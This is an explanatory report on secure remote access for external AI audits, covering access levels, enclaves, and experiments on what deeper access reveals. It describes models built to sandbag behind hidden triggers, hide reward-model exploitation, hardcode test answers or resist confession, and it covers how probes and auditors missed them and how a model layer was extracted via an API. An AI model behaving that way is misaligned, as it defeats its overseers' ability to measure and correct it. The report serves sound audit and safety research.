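# Remote secure access for auditing AI models and reviewing confidential evaluation results

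## The parties, what each protects, and the levels of access

In an external audit, someone outside the company that trained an AI model tests the model or checks the company's claims about its safety. That company, the developer, controls the model. The auditor may be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a research group such as METR or Apollo Research, or an independent researcher. Auditors often need to see material that the developer keeps confidential. Remote secure access means the technical and contractual arrangements that let them work on this material, usually over a network, without taking it away. Outside testing is new but no longer rare. The UK institute alone assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think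 tank RUSI.

Suppose a developer states, before releasing a new model, that it gives no useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A government institute wants to check this claim using test questions it has written with weapons specialists. Some of the questions would be dangerous to publish. The simplest check would be to run them on a copy of the model on the institute's own machines. The developer refuses because this would mean handing over the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. It instead offers access through its API (application programming interface), which lets outside software send prompts to the model. The institute refuses because its questions would arrive on the developer's servers in readable form.

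The case is invented, but the deadlock is familiar to people who do this work. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe it from inside Google DeepMind in nearly the same terms: either the auditor gave up its prompts or the company gave up its weights. In practice the auditor usually gives way. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside auditor that has ever received an unprotected copy of a leading proprietary model's weights in order to keep a test secret. (With models whose weights anyone can download, the problem disappears.)

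Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. $P_M$ is the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the auditor, and $R_E$ is the information that the auditor (the "evaluator" in their terms) requires from the owner. There is a privacy problem if $P_M \cap R_E$ is not empty. The problem is mutual if the owner also requires information that the auditor wants to keep private, so that $P_E \cap R_M$ is not empty either.

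A developer can end up seeing the auditor's test questions even though it has no need to read them. It needs assurance that the auditor is staying within agreed bounds and protecting what it sees, and the easy way to get that is to watch the auditor work, which also reveals the questions. If the developer runs the API, it gets this view automatically, and the auditor has only a promise that nobody is keeping the logs.

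### What each side stands to lose

Weights are the most valuable of the four kinds of material at stake. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training a leading model, as of 2025, at tens of millions of dollars. The developer loses that investment if the weights leak, and the public is also at risk, because a thief can train the safety behaviour out of a copy. Weights have leaked through a research programme before. In February 2023, as Hurel and colleagues recount, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without restricting what they could do with the files. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

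The model's internal signals need protection along with the weights, though they reveal less at a time. They include activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input, and log-probabilities, which record how much probability the model assigned to each possible next word or word fragment. Enough of these signals can reveal the model's design. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) cite work by Carlini and colleagues in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that recovered architectural details, such as the width of a model's internal layers, from log-probabilities alone. A rule that no weights may leave the building is therefore not quite right. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a small subset of the weights would probably do an attacker little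 good, whereas the products of weights and activations might be enough to reconstruct the parameters.

The auditor needs to protect its private test. If the questions get into a model's training data, later scores rise without any improvement in the model's real abilities or safety, and everyone who relies on those scores is misled. This can happen without bad faith. Trask and colleagues cite an analysis by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test data in the training of roughly half of 31 models. A developer could also cheat deliberately, which Bucknall and colleagues compare to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software detected the official test from signs such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure, and changed the engine's behaviour accordingly. Cheating would be easier for an AI developer, since it usually knows when a test is taking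 place and controls the system throughout. Because of the danger to private tests, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark ran OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

A leak from tests that touch on weapons also harms people who have nothing to do with AI. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks, and Anthropic describes a standoff in that work, with the agency protecting classified knowledge and the company protecting its users' conversations. When they later built a filter for nuclear queries together, the agency wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that the company's staff could see. The company then tested the filter on artificial conversations it had generated, so neither side had to give the other access to its files. This method worked for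 a filter but would not work for an audit of the model itself, because the real model has to be tested on the real questions.

The developer's unpublished results are a less obvious asset. These are internal test reports, transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave, and analyses of how well the defences held. An attacker who obtained them would learn which weaknesses the developer already knows about, and a competitor would learn what the model can do and where development is heading. Transcripts may also contain hazardous material, for instance about specific pathogens. Casper and colleagues point out that developers also have reason to withhold results that show poor performance or careless risk management, since these could damage their reputation and perhaps expose them to legal liability. A secure room cannot remove that concern, because an honest audit is supposed to reveal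 such problems.

Developers also protect information about safeguards, the filters and refusal training that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Auditors who test these defences work much faster when they can see how they are designed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave two government bodies its safeguard architecture, documented vulnerabilities, detailed content rules and live scores from its filters, along with versions of the model that had no protection. The same material would give attackers much of what they need to bypass the safeguards. If it leaked, the public would bear most of the harm, and the developer would have to rebuild its defences.

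Know-how can leak without theft when an auditor who works for several developers unintentionally carries it from one to another. Encryption cannot prevent this because the knowledge is in the auditor's memory.

### How deep the access goes

People in the field describe depth of access with terms that Casper and colleagues adapted from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the model and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals or the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change inside the model would alter its output). Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access for everything that surrounds the model, including code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

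Researchers disagree on where grey-box access ends and white-box access begins. Casper and colleagues count all fine-tuning as white-box, while Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box and reserve white-box for cases where the auditor can also rewrite the loss function, the formula that defines what training rewards.

Charnock and colleagues also observed that "access" covers three things that a developer can grant separately: access to the model, information about the model, and time. They combined these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes the ones below it. They matched these levels to "appropriate" access, a phrase the EU does not define.

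| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box queries; versions saved during training; a version without refusal training; the model's written reasoning; the ability to switch filters off | Fine-tuning on any data; control over how the model picks its words; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Full access to activations, gradients and raw output scores; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; direct access to the filters |
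| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training data; the standing instructions given to the model; assertions about internal tests; a list of safeguards, with their design and performance | Settings for tools and text generation; a detailed account of internal test methods | A breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; the prompts used to train refusals |
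| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Releases with a significant jump in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the audit's result |

At AL1, an auditor receives an "assertion" about a company's internal tests, which may be no more than a yes-or-no assurance. For example, OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. An auditor needs AL3 access to read the test reports.

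The access levels differ little in how much time they prescribe, and in practice auditors get less than any level calls for. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. A developer can't make up for shallow access with extensive documentation. Charnock and colleagues point out that a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, is very hard to find from outputs alone, even for an auditor who has the whole training set. More time and better information do help auditors use the access they have. For example, log-probabilities let an auditor get a statistically firm result from fewer runs, which matters when time is short.

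Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is within developers' reach today, but AL3 has less precedent. As of January 2026, they had found no case of outside auditors trying white-box methods on a closed model. Trask and colleagues write that some evaluators receive weights for high-stakes work, but that these tend to be people with deep ties to the developer, such as its own employees.

The access-level labels need some care because their definitions vary between papers. Charnock and colleagues let an auditor see the model's raw written reasoning at AL1, but Hurel and colleagues allow this only at AL2. Hurel and colleagues also include the weights themselves in AL3, while the original AL3 only lets an auditor inspect and manipulate what the model does with them. Two parties could therefore sign a contract for "AL3 access" and disagree about whether the developer must hand over the weights, its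 most valuable file.

### Where the work happens

How deeply an auditor can look and where the material sits during the review are separate decisions. There are three basic options for where it sits.

The developer can transfer the material to the auditor, who then runs a copy on its own hardware, keeps its questions private, and can use any method it likes. The developer's secrets are then only as safe as the auditor's computers, and nobody can recall a leaked copy, as Meta found. Bringing a model into the auditor's secure environment makes most sense when the secrets that cannot leave their owner's premises are the auditor's. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the NNSA tested the Claude 3 Sonnet model in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading model.

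The auditor can instead work on-site at the developer's premises, in a secure research environment where even full white-box access carries little risk of a copy leaving. Other fields accept the expense of on-site work; the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests borrowing from company mergers, where "clean teams" study a rival's confidential files in isolated "clean rooms" and take no part in decisions that the knowledge could taint. On-site access protects the developer well but protects the auditor much less, because the auditor's test questions are then on the premises of the company being tested.

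With remote access, the material stays on machines the auditor does not control. An ordinary API gives shallow access, but remote access can go much deeper. Casper and colleagues use "de facto white-box" for an interface that lets an auditor run any white-box procedure but not copy the parameters. In their comparison of auditing techniques, such an interface supports everything that full white-box access does, except copying. Remote access is worth taking seriously mainly because a developer could, in principle, grant AL3 without sending the weights to anyone. When they wrote, building an interface that open and still leak-proof was an unsolved research problem. If the developer runs the interface, it can also see the auditor's questions, as it can with an ordinary API.

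One solution is for a neutral third party that both sides trust to hold both the model and the questions. Bucknall and colleagues consider this and see the difficulty as political, since developers would have to give up some control and somebody would have to vouch for the third party. The technical alternative is to have a machine do the third party's job.

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated part of a computer designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its memory. The developer can send in its model and the auditor can send in its questions, both encrypted in transit, and only the agreed results come out.

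Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the software an enclave is running. Both parties check it before they send anything in, so neither has to rely on the other's assurances about what will happen to its material.

Enclaves still require trust. Trask and colleagues explain that the two parties rely on the chip's manufacturer and the computer's operator not to collude against them, and on the approved software having no security holes.

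Every arrangement, whether it depends on hardware, contracts or a locked room, raises three questions: whether it protects both the auditor's and the developer's secrets, whether it proves what was tested, and who can use it. Proof matters because a developer has a commercial motive to show the auditor a cautious version of a model and sell the public a more obliging one, and perfect secrecy would make such a switch harder to notice. A government institute with a classified computing facility can accept terms that a university group or a small non-profit cannot meet.

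## Experiments on what auditors learn from deeper access

A secure way to show outsiders a model's internals is worth building only if auditors find things there that they would otherwise miss. Casper and colleagues argued in January 2024 that they would. As far as the public knew then, voluntary outside audits of leading proprietary models had relied on prompts, outputs and a little documentation.

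They argue that there are far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Testing can therefore prove that a model can give harmful answers, by finding one, but it can't rule this out. Outputs also depend on the filters around the model, so an auditor can't tell whether the model itself would refuse if a filter failed.

With access to gradients, auditors can use software to calculate which changes to a prompt are likely to produce harmful outputs, instead of guessing. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training only suppressed. Interpretability tools, which translate activations into concepts people recognise, may give evidence that a problem is absent. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Outputs can only provide examples for or against this, but if a classifier can't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones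 using the model's activations, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to either group.

This was a survey of other people's research, not an experiment. One of its examples slightly weakens the case for deeper access, because an auditor without access to a closed model's gradients can sometimes use an open model's instead. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were prompts that researchers had optimised using the gradients of open models.

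Cathy O'Neil, a professional algorithm auditor, replied on her blog, mathbabe, in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She thinks an audit should establish whether a system is harming people and leave the cause to the engineers who fix it. She collects records of how the system treated real people, so she doesn't depend on invented inputs. Her position is strong for a hiring tool or a hospital algorithm. But an unreleased model has no such records, and an audit should find out whether a model could help build a weapon before it has done so. O'Neil also says she doesn't care about a system's reasoning as long as it consistently passes the tests, which assumes that it will behave the same way outside them.

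Cen and Alur (2024) make a similar assumption in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because they think its results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. Researchers have since deliberately built models that break this assumption.

### Whether a dangerous ability is gone or only suppressed

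The clearest evidence for deeper access concerns unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to try to remove biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They kept eight versions from each method and added one model that another team had published, for a total of 65 models.

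They attacked these models in eleven ways. Five attacks only searched for prompts that would bring the knowledge back. The other six tampered with the model: two disturbed its internal signals, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it, in one case on harmless text.

The original model answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice biology questions correctly. The method that best balanced unlearning against general usefulness cut this to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so an auditor who could only write prompts would have reported that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack, however, raised it to 66%.

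On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed prompt attacks that it had withheld from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 models. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step restored more than 25 percentage points, and one step is surely too little training to teach a model biology from scratch. The one method that mostly resisted fine-tuning also impaired its model's fluency.

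These results are less directly relevant to a model that the public can reach only through prompts, since ordinary users can't fine-tune it. Che and colleagues compare tampering to testing a building under more weight than it will ever carry. They also checked whether tampering results help predict the worst behavior that prompts can elicit. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83, when the four included tampering attacks. The stronger reasons to run such tests on a closed model are that its weights can leak and that some developers sell fine-tuning to customers.

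The attacks that did best here need only fine-tuning, so AL2, the middle access level, is enough to run them. Auditors with this access won't have to write every attack themselves, since *TamperBench* (2026) collects many tampering attacks and defences in one toolkit.

### Whether a model has a hidden objective

In early 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward model, the automated judge that scores answers during training, and to hide this. The flaws rewarded odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the successful teams had access to the weights and the training data,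 while the team that failed had only API access.

This result doesn't clearly show that white-box access helped, because only one team worked through the API, and it lacked both the training data and access to the model's internals. Some of the training documents described the flaws in plain English, so an auditor could find those descriptions with a text search, without looking inside the model.

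API access was also of some use. When Anthropic's researchers had the model continue a passage about an assistant's strange behaviour, instead of answering as the assistant, 11.4% of the samples revealed something. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model from Meta, and the same technique revealed almost nothing.

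They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into separate features, and found one feature that became active wherever the model showed one of its habits, such as adding a needless decimal point or recommending a film. They didn't repeat the game, so nobody knows whether finding this feature would have helped an audit team. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and an auditor who didn't already know the answer could easily have ignored it.

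*AuditBench*, by Sheshadri and colleagues, replaced the human teams with an AI agent, so the exercise could be repeated thousands of times. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery and a quiet preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and got ten guesses per investigation.

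With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box, and in each of them a second model wrote many varied prompts on the agent's behalf:

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Many prompts asking the model to continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Many prompts asking it to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
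| Many prompts that supply the opening words of its reply | 51.6% |
| Changing its activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed model internals raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but lowered it by almost four points on those with the tougher training against confession. The attempt to make models more honest did worst because they often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

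The agent was partly to blame. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features about competitive programming, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles. A person might have followed up on programming. In another case, the same tool helped the agent catch a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 without it, but with two of the black-box tools the agent caught it in 15. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

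Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* with three kinds of secret: a forbidden word, an encoded instruction and the user's gender. Supplying the first words of the model's reply revealed the secret more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings. Internal tools also beat a simple baseline in most settings, though by a smaller margin. These tools are limited because a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on the secret, which leaves little trace of it in the activations.

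These black-box methods need more than a standard chat window. The auditor must be able to write part of the model's reply, write the user's side of the conversation, or drop the chat format altogether. A developer can allow all of this without revealing any activations, and it seems to be the easiest way to improve audits for hidden behaviours.

### Whether a model underperforms on purpose

A model that does badly on a dangerous-capability test may be unable to do the task, or it may be sandbagging (concealing what it can do). *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors can tell the difference. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to say which were sandbagging and on which tests.

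The red team had trained two of the five models, both based on Llama 3.3 70B, to imitate a much weaker model unless the input contained a hidden trigger. Cedar underperformed on many tests, while Oak did so only on hacking challenges. Oak's trigger was a change from four-space to two-space indentation in the description of its tools. Two of the three honest models had distracting habits, such as double negatives or sudden switches of language.

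The blue team had the model weights throughout, but in the first phase the rules allowed it only to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. After 160 person-hours, it had classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two dishonest models.

The activations had pointed to Cedar. The team had trained linear probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in activations, and Cedar repeatedly scored high on them. But the probes also gave high scores to honest answers that contained double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to overrule what it saw in the transcripts.

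In the second phase, the team could train the models and had another 80 person-hours. It fine-tuned four of the five models, each time on many repetitions of a single correct solution to a test question. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team's stated probability that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. In the end, the team still judged only two of the five models correctly. It ran out of time before trying fine-tuning on the hacking challenges, where fine-tuning would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

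Fine-tuning worked better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. It restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but it also raised the science test score of one model that wasn't sandbagging by 10 points, enough to keep that model under suspicion. Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers to train away any underperformance before testing, whether or not anyone can prove it was there. This would show a regulator how capable the model is, which is what the regulator most needs to know, but not whether the model or its developer had tried to mislead anyone.

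Training on other tasks didn't unlock Oak, so the training example had to come from the test itself. If the fine-tuning runs on the developer's servers, an auditor with a private test has to give the developer at least one question of that kind with a worked answer.

The rules also somewhat favoured internal methods, because the red team could train its models against black-box detection but not against tools that read activations. Earlier research had shown that training against those tools can fool them too. In a practice game with cruder models, the blue team had used transcripts alone to identify one of two sandbaggers and correctly clear every honest model. One blue team and ten models across both games are too few to calculate a reliable detection rate.

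### Trading access against data and compute

Goyal and colleagues measured access together with two other resources an auditor might lack, whereas most of this research considers access alone. Their framework describes an audit's resources as $r = (\ell, n, p)$. The depth of access, $\ell$, ranges from the model's output alone, through log-probabilities, to its hidden layers, which are the successive stages of its computation. The number of queries or transcripts is $n$, and $p$ is the number of parameters in the probe, a small neural network that stands in for the auditor.

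They trained probes for every combination of resources on a grid and recorded $P(r)$, the best performance that any of their probe designs achieved with those resources. Points with equal $P(r)$ form a level curve. If one curve passes through both "deep access, few queries" and "shallow access, many queries", an auditor can trade one for the other. If extra access never moves the auditor to a curve with higher performance, it doesn't help with that audit. $P(r)$ is a lower bound on achievable performance, because a better method might do more with the same resources.

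The first task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups:

$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=0]\,\right|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the prediction and $A$ marks the group. The team trained 1,650 small classifiers. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. With reasonably large probes, going from 4 queries to 100 cut it by 0.04 to 0.10. Full access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This small gain is expected, because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, and the auditor can already see the outputs. The result supports O'Neil's position on the kind of audit she does.

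In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. The probe was scored by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the final prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The test assumes that the layers match the response, but a developer who runs the interface could try to fake the layers too.

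The third task was to spot lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The first hidden layer the probe could see, the one nearest the output, added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Data helped, but on average it didn't make up for missing access:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

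A developer could therefore offer auditors one layer instead of the whole model, and the audit would lose very little accuracy. The trade-off between access and accuracy varies between models, though. Probes that read only the reply text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral extra data could make up for the missing layers.

These results hold for the kind of lie the probes were trained on, where the model was told to deceive. On other kinds, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and the most data. When models lied by changing their answer under pressure, probes for two of the models did no better than guessing, and deeper access made the results worse. The extra detail probably let the probes learn the peculiarities of one type of lie. An auditor looking for deception in a new model doesn't know which type to expect.

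"Compute" also has a narrow meaning in these results. The lie-detecting probes had at most 30,000 parameters, so the finding that larger ones helped little doesn't show whether an auditor would benefit from running a huge number of queries or a team of AI agents. In *AuditBench*, having a second model write many prompts helped more than any view of the internals.

### From small open models to frontier models

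Much of this evidence comes from a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, with behaviours that researchers planted by brief extra training. Such training leaves traces that are unusually easy to read in the activations, so the results overstate how well internal methods work. In an early draft by Cywiński and colleagues, internal tools looked very effective at finding the forbidden word, but most of that apparent strength disappeared after they mixed ten times as much unrelated chat into the training data. A secret that emerged gradually over months of ordinary training might be even harder to find.

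Other differences could make frontier models easier to audit. The sandbagging models were trained to underperform automatically, so they had no need to reason about it. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning. Investigator agents are also improving, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better ones to need less help with their tools.

The fine-tuning results have the most consistent support, since two separate groups found that a little training recovers suppressed abilities. But they may not fully carry over to other models and tasks. Training on another model's worked answer can disrupt a reasoning model's thinking, and open-ended work such as scientific research may have no example answer to train on. A capable model might also perform well whenever it detects that it is being trained and keep underperforming elsewhere, a possibility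 that none of these experiments tested.

The evidence from human auditors is thinner. It comes from five teams in two games, and only Anthropic's game gave different teams different access.

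## Expert assessments of what outside access can leak

Developers withhold deeper access largely because they fear it would expose more than they intend. Public evidence on this risk is thin, since companies disclose few security incidents and have no common system for reporting them. The fullest account comes from expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues gathered for their May 2026 RUSI report. RUSI's taskforce on secure access held three online workshops between October and December 2025, covering in turn the risks, the kinds of access that create them, and ways to reduce them. Through the workshops and individual consultations, 39 experts contributed, including AI developers' staff, auditors, cybersecurity specialists and officials.

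Google funded the work, and it has a stake in how dangerous outside access looks because it decides how much access outsiders get to its own models. But auditors also took part, and Hurel and colleagues' first recommendation is not to let security concerns impede safety-critical testing, which would not help a developer seeking reasons to restrict access. The report covers only closed models, and only private auditing organisations and independent researchers, not government regulators.

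### Seven risks and one outcome

The taskforce settled on seven risks. It added "weaponisation", the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of several of them.

| Risk | What happens | Example in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone obtains a working copy of the model | OpenAI's allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek copied its models by querying them |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | US charges against a former Google employee over trade secrets about its AI data centres |
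| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself, for instance by planting a backdoor | WormGPT, a criminal tool built on an open model |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets round the safeguards without changing the model | A flaw that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data through Microsoft's Copilot |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive material gets out by mistake | Meta's LLaMA leak |
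| Credential compromise | Someone steals an authorised user's login | The theft of access tokens from a chatbot connected to companies' Salesforce data |
| Access persistence | Access stays open after the authorised period | A folder of fine-tuning guidance that an Anthropic contractor left open |
| Weaponisation (outcome) | Someone uses the model to do harm | A criminal's use of Claude Code in attacks that may have affected at least 17 organisations |

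Hurel and colleagues chose these as recent examples of each risk, and most have nothing to do with audits. None involves an auditor leaking a closed model's secrets. The LLaMA leak comes closest, because Meta had given the files to approved outside researchers. The contractor's folder is a poor example of its category, since the fault was a wrong setting and nobody had kept access longer than they should have. The lack of audit cases is only mildly reassuring, because few auditors have had deep enough access to leak much, and a leak might never have become public.

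According to the report, some of the threats are hypothetical, meaning they should work in theory, given how current models are built, but nobody has documented them in use. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a later account of the project, describes it as a major challenge to distinguish existing threats from potential ones.

### Which access feeds which risk

The taskforce then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means that the access is the main means of attack, so the attack would be much harder without it. Medium means the access helps meaningfully, and low means its contribution is indirect or limited. A dash marks a combination the taskforce considered not applicable.

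| What the auditor can reach | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Unrevoked access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, reading only | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
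| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

These ratings are expert judgements, informed by published research and reported incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and open to revision. A high rating means the access would help an attacker a lot. The ratings don't measure the probability of an attack or the size of the damage, so a developer can't use the table alone to decide whether an audit is worth the risk.

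The ability to change a model's internals was judged the most dangerous kind of access, with four high ratings. Someone who can rewrite weights can remove safety training or plant a backdoor, and the change affects everyone who later uses that copy, whereas a jailbreak ends with the session. This is a problem for auditors because fine-tuning, a form of write access, was the most consistently useful technique in the experiments on suppressed abilities. The matrix puts a fine-tuning service and direct editing of the weights in the same row, although they differ a great deal in practice. Most of the dangers in that row shrink if an auditor fine-tunes a disposable copy that never leaves the developer's servers and never goes back into the product.

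According to the taskforce, stolen credentials and accounts left open make every other risk worse, because an intruder can do whatever the auditor was allowed to do. The table supports this only in part. It has a dash instead of a rating for stolen credentials under "tools and environment", but that doesn't mean this kind of access is safe. It includes login tokens, and another table in the same report lists credential theft as one of its risks. A newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor. Going by the article, the contractor wasn't an auditor, but intruders could use an auditor's login in the same way.

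Evaluation results matter most for anyone who wants to review a developer's unpublished tests. The taskforce places them, along with ordinary queries, among the lowest risks overall, but rates them high for accidental exposure. Nobody can rebuild a model from a test report, but the weaknesses it lists would help an attacker. The overall ranking doesn't follow a simple count of high ratings, which would put configuration settings below both evaluation results and queries because they have none.

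*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes twelve scenarios for remote testing and scores each from 1 to 5 on how capable the attacker would have to be and how much the incident depends on intent to harm. An access key accidentally posted online scores 1 on both scales. State espionage scores 5 on both, as does an attack that infers secrets from a machine's timing or power use. A scenario involving a disgruntled contractor scores high on intent but low on capability.

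In seven of the twelve scenarios, the attacker needs no more skill than an opportunistic professional hacker. Routine precautions would therefore address many of the scenarios, but not attacks by the states that developers worry about most. Like the RUSI ratings, the scores are judgements, and neither exercise estimates how often such incidents happen.

### Who has to do what

For each risk, Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual controls and say who is responsible. The developer is responsible for all the technical controls, which include environments that nothing can be exported from, secure enclaves for work on weights, hardware login keys and accounts that expire automatically. Both sides are responsible for the contractual controls, which are duties to destroy data, report breaches and tell the developer about a dangerous capability within a set number of hours.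 In return, researchers acting in good faith would get legal protection.

The developer and the auditor also share responsibility for nearly all the procedural controls, such as security training, session logs, offboarding checklists and staff screening (which can keep smaller auditors out). The exception is capability reconstruction, where the developer alone approves access and reviews the pattern of queries. The report does not make the auditor solely responsible for any control.

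The list includes no controls specifically for model manipulation, although this is one of the risks for which write access scores high. The closest entry is "sandboxed fine-tuning", which is listed under jailbreaks.

Some of the controls also disadvantage the auditor, because the developer can see the auditor's test through session logs and query reviews. None of the taskforce's seven risks covers this disclosure.

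Little is known about how well the controls work on real services. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of models offered as online services. Researchers in those studies tested defences on production services at less than half the rate they tested attacks.

### What has leaked through ordinary interfaces

The matrix rates the risk of theft through ordinary queries as medium, and published research supports taking that risk seriously. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the complete final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through OpenAI's API for under $20. This layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token (a word or word fragment). They could recover the layer only up to a mathematical transformation, but after they corrected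 for that, it was nearly identical to the real one.

The result also revealed the models' widths, 1,024 and 2,048, which had never been public. The team found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo as well, but OpenAI asked it not to publish the number. The team estimated that extracting that model's final layer would cost between $2,000 and $8,000, depending on the version. OpenAI had agreed to the experiment in advance, and the researchers deleted what they had taken.

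Carlini and colleagues extracted one layer, which is a small part of a model. They saw no obvious way to extract the others and no immediate practical consequence of knowing this one. They considered the work important because no one had previously extracted precise information about the parameters of a deployed model of this type.

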